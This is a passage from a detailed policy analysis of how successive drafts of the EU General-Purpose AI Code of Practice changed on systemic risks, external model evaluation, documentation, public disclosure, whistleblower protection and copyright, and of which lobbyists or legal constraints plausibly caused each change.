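The final Code therefore still contains the legal test that had kept discrimination off the mandatory list. It calls specificity to high-impact capabilities an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk. But a company must now consider risks to fundamental rights before ruling them out, whereas the third draft required it to add a risk only if it could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it.

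Three smaller additions make it easier to argue that a rights risk passes the test:

- The list of dangerous capabilities now includes those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The third draft had no such item.
- "Disregard for fundamental rights" is now an example of a model's misalignment with human values.
- A model's reach counts as a contributing characteristic, which helps with risks that are serious mainly because so many people use the same model. The third draft's list of characteristics did not mention reach.

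The first of these is the most telling because it describes a capability that produces rights harms, and the chairs' legal argument had been that such harms did not come from high-impact capabilities. Drafters who only wanted to tidy up the text would have had little reason to add it.

The timing also fits the protesters' claim to have caused the changes. The chairs received the objections before they finished the text, and the changes went in the direction the protesters wanted. Large companies are unlikely to have asked for them, because a wider duty to identify risks meant more work for providers, and Microsoft was still trying to shorten the mandatory list in April. In March, the chairs had reportedly told civil society groups to expect only minor changes, so something may have persuaded them to do more after that.

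But other explanations are possible. The five types of risk closely follow the Act's definition of systemic risk, and the chairs or the Commission's lawyers could have adopted them just to align the Code with the law. The chairs rewrote much of the chapter in the final round anyway. National governments and the Commission also had access to the drafters during those months and may have wanted the same changes.

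The protests therefore plausibly led to the wider duty, and the case for this is somewhat stronger than the case that Google and Microsoft caused the demotion. The credit cannot be divided among the protesters, because the civil society groups and the Act's negotiators wanted similar things within a few weeks of each other, and the chairs named none of them when explaining the final text.

The final Code leaves discrimination out of its four specified risks but includes fundamental rights among its five types of risk. Readers could conclude either that the protests failed or that the chairs restored what they had removed, depending on which list they look at and which earlier draft they compare it with. Discrimination has a weaker position than it had in the first draft, but fundamental rights in general have a stronger one than in the third.

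The wider duty also depends on how strictly the AI Office applies the word "specific". If the Commission adopts the narrow reading the chairs asked for, most companies will be able to list discrimination as a possible risk and then exclude it. Excluding it would be much harder to justify under CDT's broader reading.

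## Who kept outside evaluation in the Code, and who narrowed it?

External assessment, in which independent experts evaluate a model, is the main check on a company's own judgement of the model's systemic risks. Providers opposed a strict duty from the start, but the chairs kept one in all four texts. By July 2025 they had dropped several other checks: the KPIs, the targets for engineering hours and a separate assessment of models still in development.

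### External assessment in the four texts

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only for risks that the company cannot show to be no greater than before, or cannot assess itself | All identified systemic risks | All identified systemic risks, but model evaluations only |
| Exempt models | None listed | Models that add no risk to those on the EU market | "Similarly safe or safer" models and "safely derived" ones | "Similarly safe or safer" models, judged risk by risk |
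| If the company finds no evaluator | Not covered | It relies on its own assessment and explains why | It allows for the extra uncertainty | It allows for the extra uncertainty and explains why |
| Who qualifies | Open question | The AI Office, or skilled experts with security and independence safeguards | Experts recognised by the AI Office, or skilled experts with security safeguards | Skilled experts with security safeguards |
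| After release | "Meaningful" testing, as appropriate | "Non-restrictive" access | Remote access, with free credits | Free access, unless the model is exempt |

Stakeholders disagreed on the first draft's open questions about outside assessment, including how to allow for an immature evaluation industry. According to the chairs' notes in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, some stakeholders wanted stricter rules and others wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary. Providers in particular objected that few organisations could do the work yet and that it might be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company would need an outsider's permission to release a model.

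The chairs responded in December 2024 by limiting the outside evaluation duty to some risks, making the results due only at release, and letting companies disagree with the results. There is good evidence that providers as a group brought about these limits, because the chairs named providers and described the revision as a response to such concerns. The evidence is not enough to attribute the limits to any single company.

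In March 2025, however, the chairs made outside assessment harder to avoid. Until then, a company could avoid it by offering "sufficient evidence" that its model added no risk. Under the third draft, it had to meet a list of conditions. For example, the model could not score higher than an existing one on relevant benchmarks (standardised tests) or have additional capabilities. The chairs wrote that stakeholders had asked them what counted as sufficient evidence.

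Gaia Marcus directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of AI and data. She thought the chairs had "considerably diluted" the Code's safeguards since the first draft, but she welcomed the change that made it harder for providers to "self-exclude" from outside assessment.

The third draft also contained concessions. Some stakeholders still doubted that there were enough evaluators, so the chairs delayed the duty until 2 November 2025. They also let companies turn down evaluators who would not protect trade secrets, and stressed that the AI Office did not have to be involved before release. The list of evaluator qualifications no longer mentioned conflict-of-interest policies, although evaluators still had to be "independent".

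The chairs narrowed the role of outside evaluators in the final text. The third draft called for external "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but the final text, by Samwald and colleagues, calls only for external model evaluations. This matters for questions that tests cannot settle, such as whether a company's threshold for acceptable risk is sensible. The second draft had also encouraged companies to let outsiders examine their safety frameworks and reports as a whole. The final text mentions external assurance of a company's risk management only "as appropriate".

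### What evaluators can see and publish

In black-box testing, evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators also need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks. Farrell worked for the think tank Pour Demain.

The second draft committed companies to work towards giving evaluators a partial or full view of how a model works. In the third draft, the chairs allowed this where necessary, but told companies to grant "the lowest level of access sufficient" for rigorous work. They dropped that instruction from the final text, which lists what evaluators may need, including data on the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell's argument plausibly helped, although the chairs were already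 moving this way before the paper appeared in March 2025.

The final text also protects evaluators who test a model after its release. If the evaluators follow certain rules, companies may not retaliate against them for their testing or published findings. Companies also may not train models on the evaluators' tests without permission. A company can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. An indicator in the second draft had suggested 60 days' notice.

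### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

The exemption works by comparison. To use it for a particular risk, a company has to:

1. choose a "safe reference model" that it knows well and has no reasonable grounds to consider unacceptably risky;
2. check that the new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen;
3. run light benchmarks and confirm that the new model scores no higher, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
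4. check for any other known difference that could materially raise the risk.

A company might train one large model and two smaller ones at the same time. If outside evaluators test the large model and the company shows that the model's risks are acceptable, it may be able to release the smaller ones without further outside testing. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk *The EU Code of Practice* used Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as an example and called the clause "pretty broad ranging".

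The reference model must either have completed the Code's full risk process or have been on the market before the chairs published the final text. An older model can therefore serve as the reference even if it does not comply with the Code and no outsider has ever tested it. The third draft had a similar rule, with a cut-off date of 2 May 2025.

In other respects, the final exemption is looser than the one in the third draft. It allows for minor gains in capability, which the third draft did not. It also applies the test to each risk separately, so a model with new biological capabilities could still be exempt from outside testing for cyber offence. The exemption also covers evaluators' access after release, which the third draft required even for similarly safe models.

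But the chairs also added safeguards. Companies must allow a safety margin for what they do not know about the reference model. If that model turns out not to be safe enough to serve as a reference, they have six months to find another or do the work they skipped. A company probably cannot use the exemption for a long series of small improvements, because each reference model must have completed the full process unless it predates the Code, and a model that relied on the exemption appears not to have done so.

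The chairs did not explain these last changes. Providers benefited from the looser rules, but that does not show which providers, if any, brought them about.

### KPIs, engineering hours and regular reviews

| Duty | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPIs | Most still to come | Preliminary, many with numerical targets | None | None |
| Engineering effort in testing | "Best-in-class" | Targets of 75% and 33% | "Sufficient" budgets | "Adequate" budgets |
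| Review of the safety framework | Every year | Every six months | Every 12 months, or after material changes | Every 12 months, or sooner if events undermine it |
| Update of a model's risk report | Every six months, or after major changes | Unclear; some stakeholders read it as every six months | After material changes | After material changes, and every six months for the most capable models |
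| Assessment sent to the AI Office during development | None required by a fixed date | Review of the framework | Assessment of the specific model | No separate assessment |

Under the engineering targets, a company would aim to spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's full capabilities as on its largest project outside safety when testing for the most serious risks. For lower risks, the target was 33%. Under other indicators, larger companies would have spent 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work, or used state-of-the-art methods for 80% of the tests on the most serious risks.

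In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs explained that many KPIs were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without achieving its purpose. For example, it could raise its share of state-of-the-art tests by dropping older tests that were still useful. The chairs added that counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers and "would not be sufficient either".

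This explanation is credible because it follows from a principle the chairs had already published. In December, they wrote that the Code should avoid unnecessary proxy metrics, and they called the KPIs preliminary. The AI Act asks for KPIs only "as appropriate", so the chairs were free to drop them. Companies' complaints may have contributed, but the chairs' judgement explains the change about as well.

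Lobbying better explains the change to the six-monthly reviews. The second draft had required companies to check every six months whether their safety framework was adequate, and to check six months after each release whether they had followed it. In March, the chairs reported that many stakeholders, "in particular providers", saw this as too much paperwork for the little safety it added, and strongly preferred reviews after material changes. The chairs then removed the separate check on whether companies had followed their frameworks and made the adequacy review yearly. This is good evidence that providers as a group caused the change.

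However, the providers lost some of what they had won. Under the final text, companies must again use their yearly review to report any cases in which they did not follow their frameworks. Under the third draft, they had to report these only when they updated a model's risk report. The chairs also restored six-monthly updates of the risk reports for each company's most capable models. A company can skip an update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk.

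The final Code does not include the third draft's assessment of unfinished models. Once a company knows that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold, it has two weeks to notify the AI Office. The third draft would have required it to send an assessment of that model within another four weeks, covering the model's expected capabilities, the risks found so far, the planned safeguards and any dangers during development. The AI Office could then have raised concerns while the model was still in training.

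Under the final text, the company must confirm its general framework within four weeks of the notification, but the AI Office might not receive a full account of the model's risks until release. The Ada Lovelace Institute had welcomed the third draft's "mechanism for pre-deployment information sharing", probably meaning this assessment, and hoped the chairs would make it more robust. But the chairs had said in March that they expected to streamline this part of the Code further, so they had planned some reduction before the last round of comments.

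### What Microsoft asked for in February 2025

In February 2025, about a month before the third draft appeared, Microsoft sent the German economics ministry a two-page paper on the second draft. The paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, called many of the safety commitments "overly prescriptive" or duplicative and made three requests about assessment.

Microsoft argued that fixed percentages for engineering hours would lock in current methods instead of encouraging new techniques and automation. The third draft contained no percentages, as Microsoft wanted, but the chairs gave different reasons and did not mention automation.

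Microsoft thought six-monthly reports on whether companies had adequate frameworks and followed them would divert safety staff to "redundant documentation". It wanted companies to report when a model's risk profile shifted significantly instead. The third draft largely adopted this approach, although companies still had to review their frameworks every year.

Microsoft objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, along with sufficient time, engineering support and computing budgets. The chairs deleted "non-restrictive". They also clarified that API access, which lets evaluators query a model remotely, would be enough after release, and that companies could set stricter conditions for more sensitive versions.

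But they kept the other resources and described them in more detail, giving 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. They also required companies to give non-commercial researchers free API credits. Microsoft had suggested that the Code recognise alternatives such as bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), but the third draft did not let companies substitute these for access.

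Microsoft also wanted the Code to cover only models, not the products built on them. The chairs partly agreed. They dropped the requirement that companies use licence terms to make their business customers evaluate such products, but still required companies to consider how others might foreseeably use the model.

Microsoft plausibly contributed to these changes. Its paper went to a ministry, but the company could have made the same points in the provider workshops. When the chairs explained the new access rules, they quoted the phrase "non-restrictive", which Microsoft had also quoted in its paper. This is weak evidence of a link, because the phrase came from the second draft. The chairs credited only "stakeholders" or "providers", and other companies had similar reasons to object.

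### Did the AI Act allow a duty of outside testing?

Opponents of compulsory external assessment had a legal argument. Article 55 doesn't specify who should evaluate a model, but Recital 114 mentions testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". If "or" leaves the choice to the company, a Code that requires outside testing adds a duty the law doesn't contain. CCIA had made a similar argument when it complained about the first draft.

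The chairs drew a different conclusion from the same recital. In December 2024, they wrote that their revised text, which set out when external assessment was appropriate and when it was unnecessary, matched their interpretation of the recital. The words "as appropriate" support that interpretation, since they suggest that internal testing may not always be enough. The recital also does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

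The opponents were right that the Act does not explicitly require outside testing. A voluntary code can still include it, because a company that objects need not sign. The chairs could therefore have kept or dropped the duty without contradicting the Act, so the Act is a poor explanation for why they kept it.

### Why external assessment survived

The chairs' own priorities explain more. Anderljung had already called for outside scrutiny in 2023, and the first draft included the outside evaluation duty. In March 2025, the chairs extended it to more risks, although people were still complaining that there were too few evaluators. If the chairs had wanted to remove the duty, those complaints would have given them a good reason.

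External assessment also had outside support that the other duties seem to have lacked. In December, the chairs reported that some stakeholders continued to "strongly emphasise" mandatory testing before release. The civil society groups that protested against the third draft had also objected to limits on what external evaluators would examine. In their March notes on KPIs and six-monthly reviews, the chairs mentioned no one who wanted to keep those requirements.

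Safety groups and their allies plausibly helped keep the outside evaluation duty in the Code, though there is little sign that the chairs considered deleting it.

The kind of opposition also mattered. Microsoft accepted in its paper that companies give "select assessors" access under strict conditions, and objected mainly to the terms. It had also joined the Seoul commitments, which included outside evaluation. The chairs could meet many of the providers' objections by adding exemptions and confidentiality rules. A 75% target was harder to adjust this way, because a lower percentage would have been just as easy to game.

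The remaining duty is still demanding for a company about to release its most capable model yet. It must start looking for evaluators early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days. The evaluators then need enough time, and the Code again suggests at least 20 business days. Together these steps would take about eight weeks if they did not overlap.

The company must then explain to the AI Office why it chose these evaluators and whether their findings affected its decision to release the model. It must also share their available reports, as far as confidentiality allows. If it finds no qualified evaluator, it has to justify this and treat the model's risks as more uncertain.

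### Outside evaluation since the Code was finished

Some supporters of stricter testing welcomed the final requirement. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* said it answered "longstanding concerns" about companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) used the Code as a standard to compare outside testing at eight AI companies. These included Meta and three Chinese developers, none of which had signed the Code.

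*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes the Code as an emerging source of consistency in a field where developers take part voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms. It also warns that signatories may not find enough qualified assessors, which was the providers' main practical objection in 2024. The Code does not require evaluators to be based in the EU, but hiring from abroad may not always help, because some countries' laws on data storage and transfer can prevent foreign auditors from examining a model remotely.

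A shortage would make the exception for failed searches more important, and the public may not learn how often companies use it. Companies must justify its use to the AI Office, but their published summaries need only describe their risk assessment results at a high level. The AI Office can therefore judge much better than outside researchers whether external assessment has become routine.

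## Who reduced what companies must disclose and what protects staff who speak up?

Outside researchers can check only what companies disclose, and the chairs required less disclosure in later drafts. They shortened the documentation that providers keep for regulators and customers, made the publication of safety documents conditional, and changed whistleblower protection from a commitment to an example of good practice. The chairs' notes show that providers caused some of the cuts to publication. The AI Act's lists of required information explain most of the cuts to documentation better than lobbying does, and no company is known to have asked for the whistleblowing change.

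### What model documentation contains, and who receives it

The chairs' first draft listed the required documentation in a table, with separate columns for the AI Office and downstream providers. It included a model's capabilities, limitations, licensing, distribution and training data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice including transparency obligations* (2024). The table in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* fills about six pages. The form in the final Transparency chapter, by Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, covers less. In the comparison below, "regulators" means the AI Office and national authorities.

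| Information | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the architecture | Regulators and downstream providers | Regulators and downstream providers |
| Number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) | Total for regulators and downstream providers | Precise figure for the AI Office, a range for the others |
| Sources of the training data | Regulators and downstream providers | Regulators and downstream providers |
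| How the provider processed the data | Regulators and downstream providers | Regulators and downstream providers |
| General description of the data | Regulators and downstream providers | Regulators |
| Share of the data from each source | Regulators | Not required |
| Computation used in training | Regulators | Precise figure for the AI Office, order of magnitude for national authorities |
| Energy used in training | Regulators, with location, energy sources and emissions | Regulators, without those details |
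| Test results | Regulators | AI Office, for models with systemic risk only |

Most of the deletions came in March 2025, when the chairs replaced the table with the Model Documentation Form. They dropped the energy details, the share of data from each source, the names of the firms that manage data workers, and the number and location of those workers. They did not give a reason for each item.

However, the chairs probably cut the form back to what the Act lists. In the second draft, they underlined the words that summarised the Act's requirements, and most of the items they later dropped were their own additions. For example, the Act requires a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but not the location of the hardware or the resulting emissions. Microsoft welcomed the closer match with the Act in April 2025, but that doesn't show that it caused the change.

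This explanation fits test results less well. Article 53 of the Act includes a model's evaluation results in the technical documentation, so the chairs had a legal reason to keep them for every model. But the annex that details the documentation lists evaluation results only for models with systemic risk, and the chairs followed the annex.

They also relaxed the rules on acceptable use policies, which tell users what they may and may not do with a model. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the first draft required providers to publish such a policy. An appendix to the second draft describes what the policy should contain, including how the provider monitors use and when it closes accounts. Since the third draft, providers have been able to state on the form that they have no such policy.

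### When a company has to hand the documentation over

Downstream providers should receive their part of the documentation without having to ask, while regulators receive theirs only on request. Under the second draft, national authorities could apparently ask a company directly. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* routes these requests through the AI Office, which must state the legal basis and purpose and ask only for strictly necessary items. This change protects companies from broad requests, but the chairs based it on the Act's articles about information requests, so it is weak evidence of a concession.

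Under the final text, if downstream providers need further information to understand a model or meet their own legal duties, the model's provider must normally answer within 14 days. The third draft had required only that it answer in "a timely manner".

The third draft required providers to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's withdrawal from the market, which BEUC had welcomed. The final text counts the ten years from the model's release, which shortens the period for any model that stays on the market for a while. Article 54 of the Act also counts from release for the documents that a non-EU provider's representative must keep, so the chairs may simply have copied it. But the final text lengthened the minimum period for keeping the separate safety documentation on models with systemic risk, from 12 months after a model's retirement to ten years after its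 release.

### What the trade-secret argument achieved

Microsoft objected to several items on the third draft's form in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It argued that they went beyond the Act or could expose trade secrets without helping regulators. The final form shows how far it got:

- **Computation used to run the model:** Microsoft wanted this item removed because it thought the Act covered only computation used in development. The chairs kept it and added a footnote explaining that running a model is part of its energy consumption, which the Act does cover.
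- **Synthetic data:** Microsoft wanted to delete the description of how a provider generates artificial training data, and with which models. The chairs kept it.
- **Amount of training data:** Microsoft asked for ranges instead of precise numbers. The AI Office still gets at least two significant figures, but national authorities now get a figure that can be rounded to one.
- **Unusual architecture:** The form no longer asks how a model with systemic risk departs from standard designs. But the final safety chapter requires a detailed description of the architecture, which the AI Office can request.
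- **Harmful and personal data:** Microsoft pointed out that the Act speaks of detecting "unsuitable" data sources. The chairs adopted that term and merged two items, but the new item still covers personal data that could lead to unlawful processing.

Rounding can hide much of the detail about how much data a company used. A company that trained a model on 14.6 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) would report 15 trillion to the AI Office but could report 10 trillion to a national authority.

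Microsoft plausibly contributed to the rounding and the new wording on unsuitable data, but the chairs may have decided on their own that national authorities, which mainly supervise products built on models, needed less precision. The footnote on running costs is more revealing because it responds almost directly to Microsoft's legal objection. The chairs tended to keep items they could tie to the Act, even if a large company objected. They dealt with confidentiality mostly by limiting who sees a figure.

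The third draft would have required companies to give the AI Office a complete Safety and Security Model Report, their account of a model's systemic risks and safeguards, by the time they released the model. The final text allows redactions if national security laws require them. It also lets a company deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version. A company working with a government on defence might need the exception for redactions, but either companies or governments could have asked for it, and there is no known request from either.

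### Downstream companies wanted more disclosure

Companies that build on other firms' models did not share Microsoft's interest in secrecy. In *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*, appliedAI Institute for Europe, a Munich non-profit, represented the interests of start-ups, smaller companies and public institutions, which it expected to make up most European downstream providers. These groups depend on large, mostly foreign model providers but have little bargaining power over what those providers tell them.

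The institute liked the third draft's form because it would make models easier to compare, but was concerned that it did not give downstream providers information on architecture, data management and energy use. A company that builds a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, might need this information to manage its risks and comply with the Act. The institute accepted that trade secrets or security might sometimes prevent disclosure, but wanted the chairs to explain such cases publicly.

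The final form gives downstream providers a general description of the architecture and tells them how the provider cleaned and processed its data, but not how it obtained and selected that data. Information on energy use still goes only to regulators. The institute appears to have got only part of what it wanted. Its complaint about the architecture may have concerned a more detailed description, which downstream providers still do not receive.

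The institute could plausibly have helped, but the Act explains the result about as well. The second draft's table shows that the Act's list for downstream providers includes a model's architecture and information about its training data. Energy consumption is only on the list for regulators. The chairs did not publish the explanation of trade secrets that the institute had asked for.

Hugging Face, which hosts models that others develop and build on, called the transparency commitments in the third draft "severely diminished" and objected that downstream providers would no longer learn what a model's training data consisted of. This information helps them avoid data contamination, in which a model does well on a test because the questions were in its training data. The final form gives them the types and sources of the data, but not its general characteristics, such as the languages or subjects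 it covers.

Some of Hugging Face's criticism was mistaken about the previous draft. The company complained that information on energy, specific evaluations and the handling of personal or prohibited data was now limited to national authorities, but the second draft had already reserved all of this for regulators. The March draft mainly changed how much information regulators would receive.

### Open-source and small developers

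Hugging Face was pleased that open-source models without systemic risk did not have to use the new form. It had argued that some of the requirements were redundant for these models because their developers already publish a lot of information. But the second draft contained the same exemption, and the Act requires it, so the exemption came from the legislators rather than from comments on the drafts.

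The exemption applies only if the developer publishes the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, and lets others use, modify and distribute the model.

The final safety chapter also makes some allowance for open models. A company need not protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. The duty also ends once the company publishes the model's parameters.

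Hugging Face worried that small developers would struggle with the safety rules. It disagreed with the chairs' assumption that the rules would affect only 5 to 15 companies, because small teams were increasingly building systems that performed as well as the best. It also complained that the third draft mostly used "proportionate" to mean in proportion to the size of the risk rather than the size of the developer.

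The final text lets smaller companies give less detail in their model reports. Hugging Face's comments may have encouraged this, but the chairs' own policy is the better explanation, because they had been promising simpler rules for small companies since the first draft.

### What the public can read

The first draft called for "appropriate" public transparency about systemic risks, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice* (2024). The later versions are more specific.

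| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| When companies must publish | Always | Where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks | On the same condition, with an exemption for "similarly safe" models |
| Safety framework | The framework | The framework | A summary |
| Model report | The report or a similar document | The report or a summary of methods, results, safeguards and reasons for release | A summary with high-level results and safeguards |
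| Commercial secrets | Removable if the harm from disclosure outweighs the benefit to society | Same | Removable if sensitive |
| Deadline | Suggested: 15 working days for frameworks, 5 days for reports | None | None |

There is good evidence that providers as a group caused the first reduction in disclosure requirements. In December 2024, the chairs wrote that they had eased the rules after providers objected that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The chairs allowed companies to remove sensitive commercial information and to publish a model card, a short document describing a model, instead of the full report.

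The condition the chairs added in March 2025 matters more. A company now has to publish only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the company is the first to judge whether it is. The chairs said in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they wanted to align the text better with the Act. They acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common in the industry, which makes it harder to believe the duty was a heavy burden.

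The legal reason is stronger, because Article 55 does not require companies to publish anything. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) pointed out early on that, more generally, the first draft introduced obligations that were not in the Act. Providers had made the same point about publication before December, so they plausibly contributed to the new condition. But the chairs or the AI Office's lawyers could have reached the same conclusion by reading Article 55.

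The chairs also stopped requiring companies to weigh commercial secrecy against the benefit to society. The third draft let a company remove a sensitive detail only if publishing it would do disproportionate commercial harm, but the final text lets it remove details simply to protect sensitive commercial information. Companies also no longer have to explain in the public summary why they decided to release the model.

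The chairs published no reason for these last changes, which favour providers. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, members of the European Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. If so, providers could object to the draft when others could not, but this does not show that they asked for weaker publication rules.

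*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025), a briefing from the European Policy Centre think tank, describes public transparency as "preserved" in the final Code. The Code does keep the heading, but a company that considers publication unnecessary can comply without publishing either document.

### The groups that asked for more public transparency

CAIDP complained that the third draft required companies to disclose only their contact details and left everything else optional. This was true of the documentation rules, under which companies were "encouraged" to consider making the documented information public. CAIDP wanted them to "commit to" it.

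But the third draft had not weakened this point. It kept the second draft's encouragement almost word for word and added a duty to publish contact details. CAIDP's complaint also left out the training-data summary, which the Act requires every provider to publish. The final text still uses "encouraged", so CAIDP's request failed.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and media authenticity, called the transparency provisions "heavily eroded". It wanted a general transparency requirement for all uses of general-purpose AI, and a way for people to identify AI-generated content and trace it to the model that produced it. It argued that makers of deepfake tools would struggle to meet their own labelling duties without help from the companies that make the models.

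The chairs added neither requirement. WITNESS acknowledged that the Act contained no explicit rule of this kind for general-purpose models, and the Commission later covered the labelling of AI-generated content in a separate code. The limits of the law therefore explain the refusal better than corporate opposition does.

### From whistleblower protection to "risk culture"

Employees often learn that a model is dangerous before regulators do, and a whistleblower can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. A&O Shearman listed whistleblower protections among the governance measures in the first draft. In the second draft, the chairs made them a separate commitment, based on the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive.

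Companies with more than 50 employees would have promised to set up confidential channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. They would also have protected whistleblowers from dismissal, demotion and harassment. The suggested KPIs included anonymous hotlines and yearly awareness campaigns. According to the chairs, various stakeholders had asked them to repeat the Directive's main obligations in the Code.

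Other stakeholders then objected to the repetition because they feared that a summary in the Code could differ from the Directive and leave companies unsure which version applied. Small companies and civil society groups both wanted the Code to refer to the Directive.

The chairs responded in March 2025 by moving the summary into material for a possible recital. They replaced the commitment with a shorter one, in which companies would agree not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. They would also tell workers every year about an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed. Unlike the previous version, the new commitment covered companies of every size.

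The final text has no separate commitment on whistleblowing. Torchio and Goodgeri therefore wrote that the chairs had removed the protection, and called for its return. But some of the wording remains in the final safety chapter, which Zacherl reproduces on his website. The chapter requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

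This wording is broader than the March commitment in some ways. It covers anyone who learned the information through work for the company, which could include a contractor, and it counts bad performance reviews and a hostile workplace as retaliation. But the person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information. The examples are also linked by "and/or", so a company does not have to meet all of them.

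If a company had fired an engineer for telling the AI Office about a dangerous capability, it would clearly have breached the Code as written in the third draft. Under the final text, the AI Office would have to argue that the dismissal showed an unhealthy risk culture, and the company could cite its surveys and internal reporting channels in its defence.

### Does existing law explain the cut?

Existing law explains the March change well. Article 87 of the AI Act already applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act, so companies would have had the same duties without the Code. The chairs cited this overlap as their reason for the change, and they kept a protection of their own in the Code.

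This explanation is weaker for the final text because the March commitment no longer repeated the Directive. The commitment also covered information about any systemic risk, whether or not the company had broken the law. An engineer who discovered that a model was unexpectedly good at cyberattacks, even though the company had followed every rule, would find it harder to rely on Article 87, which concerns infringements. Article 87 also did not apply until 2 August 2026, a year after model providers' duties began.

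The chairs may have dropped the March commitment because its legal basis was weak. They had derived what they called a "modest" requirement from the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which does not mention employees. The Commission's lawyers could have considered this too weak to support a separate commitment. After publication, the safety chairs said that they had faced legal constraints, and they asked the Commission for a dedicated whistleblower channel. That request makes it unlikely that they dropped the commitment because they had lost interest.

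The evidence for lobbying is weaker. In its April paper, Microsoft asked the chairs to delete or loosen many parts of the safety rules, but not the ban on retaliation. Another company may have objected to the ban in a provider workshop, or the chairs may have dropped the commitment so that the Code would be easier to sign. Without evidence of either, the claim that companies removed whistleblower protection is unsupported.

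## Who won the changes to the copyright rules?

Neither AI companies nor rightsholders won the copyright chapter outright. The chairs loosened many of its rules in March 2025, and rightsholders protested. In July the chairs made several rules firmer again but deleted the rule on datasets obtained from third parties. The camps also varied by rule. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, sided with rightsholders on opt-outs and mostly with companies on what models produce.

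### What the law lets companies copy

Training a model on books, songs or pictures involves copying them, which usually requires the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining. A company may copy works to analyse them if it has lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out with a rights reservation. For works published online, a reservation can be machine-readable, but the directive does not specify a format. The Regional Court of Hamburg has suggested that ordinary sentences in a website's terms of use might qualify. The best-known signal is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the pages that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not visit, though it does not block crawlers that ignore it.

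### The rules in the four texts

The chairs covered much the same subjects from *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* onwards, but they kept changing what companies would promise.

| Rule | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from others | "Will undertake a reasonable copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to get assurances or check samples | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" on the use of robots.txt | No rule |
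| Robots.txt | "Will only employ" crawlers that follow it | "Commit" to employing such crawlers | "Will" employ them | "Commit" to employ them |
| Other opt-out signals | "Will make best efforts" to comply | "Commit to making best efforts" | "Make best efforts" | "Commit" to comply |
| Pirate sites | "Will take reasonable measures to exclude" them | "Reasonable and proportionate measures to exclude" widely known ones | "Make reasonable efforts to exclude" officially recognised ones | "Commit" to exclude officially recognised ones |
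| Lawful access | "Commit to ensure" it | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure" it | Will "not circumvent" paywalls and similar barriers | "Commit" not to circumvent them |
| Infringing output | "Will implement reasonable downstream copyright measures" | "Best efforts to prevent an overfitting" | "Reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk" of memorisation | "Commit" to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" |
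| Complaints | "Encouraged" to accept them | "Commit to enabling" them | "Will put a mechanism in place" | The same, and "will act on complaints" |
| Information on opt-outs | "Will make public" how they comply | "Commit to making public" the same | "Reasonable measures to enable" rightsholders to obtain it | "Commit" to "making public such information" |

"Will" and "commit" are equally firm, so the strength of a rule depends on the words that follow. A company that promises "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts" promises only to try.

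### Did Google bring in "reasonable efforts"?

The most specific known company request is in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, the unsigned lobby paper in the German register. It is probably the two-page paper Google sent to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025, because the only other two-page paper in the register from that month was Microsoft's, which covered safety reports and evaluators' access.

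The paper calls third-party opt-outs "unworkable" and the due diligence rules unclear, and warns of "substantial liability risk". It recommends limiting both duties to "reasonable efforts". Three weeks later, the chairs used that phrase three times in the copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The chairs could have taken the matching phrase from their own earlier wording. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published two months before the paper, begins the heading of its dataset rule with "Make reasonable efforts". The first draft had already referred to "reasonable" due diligence and to "best efforts" on opt-outs.

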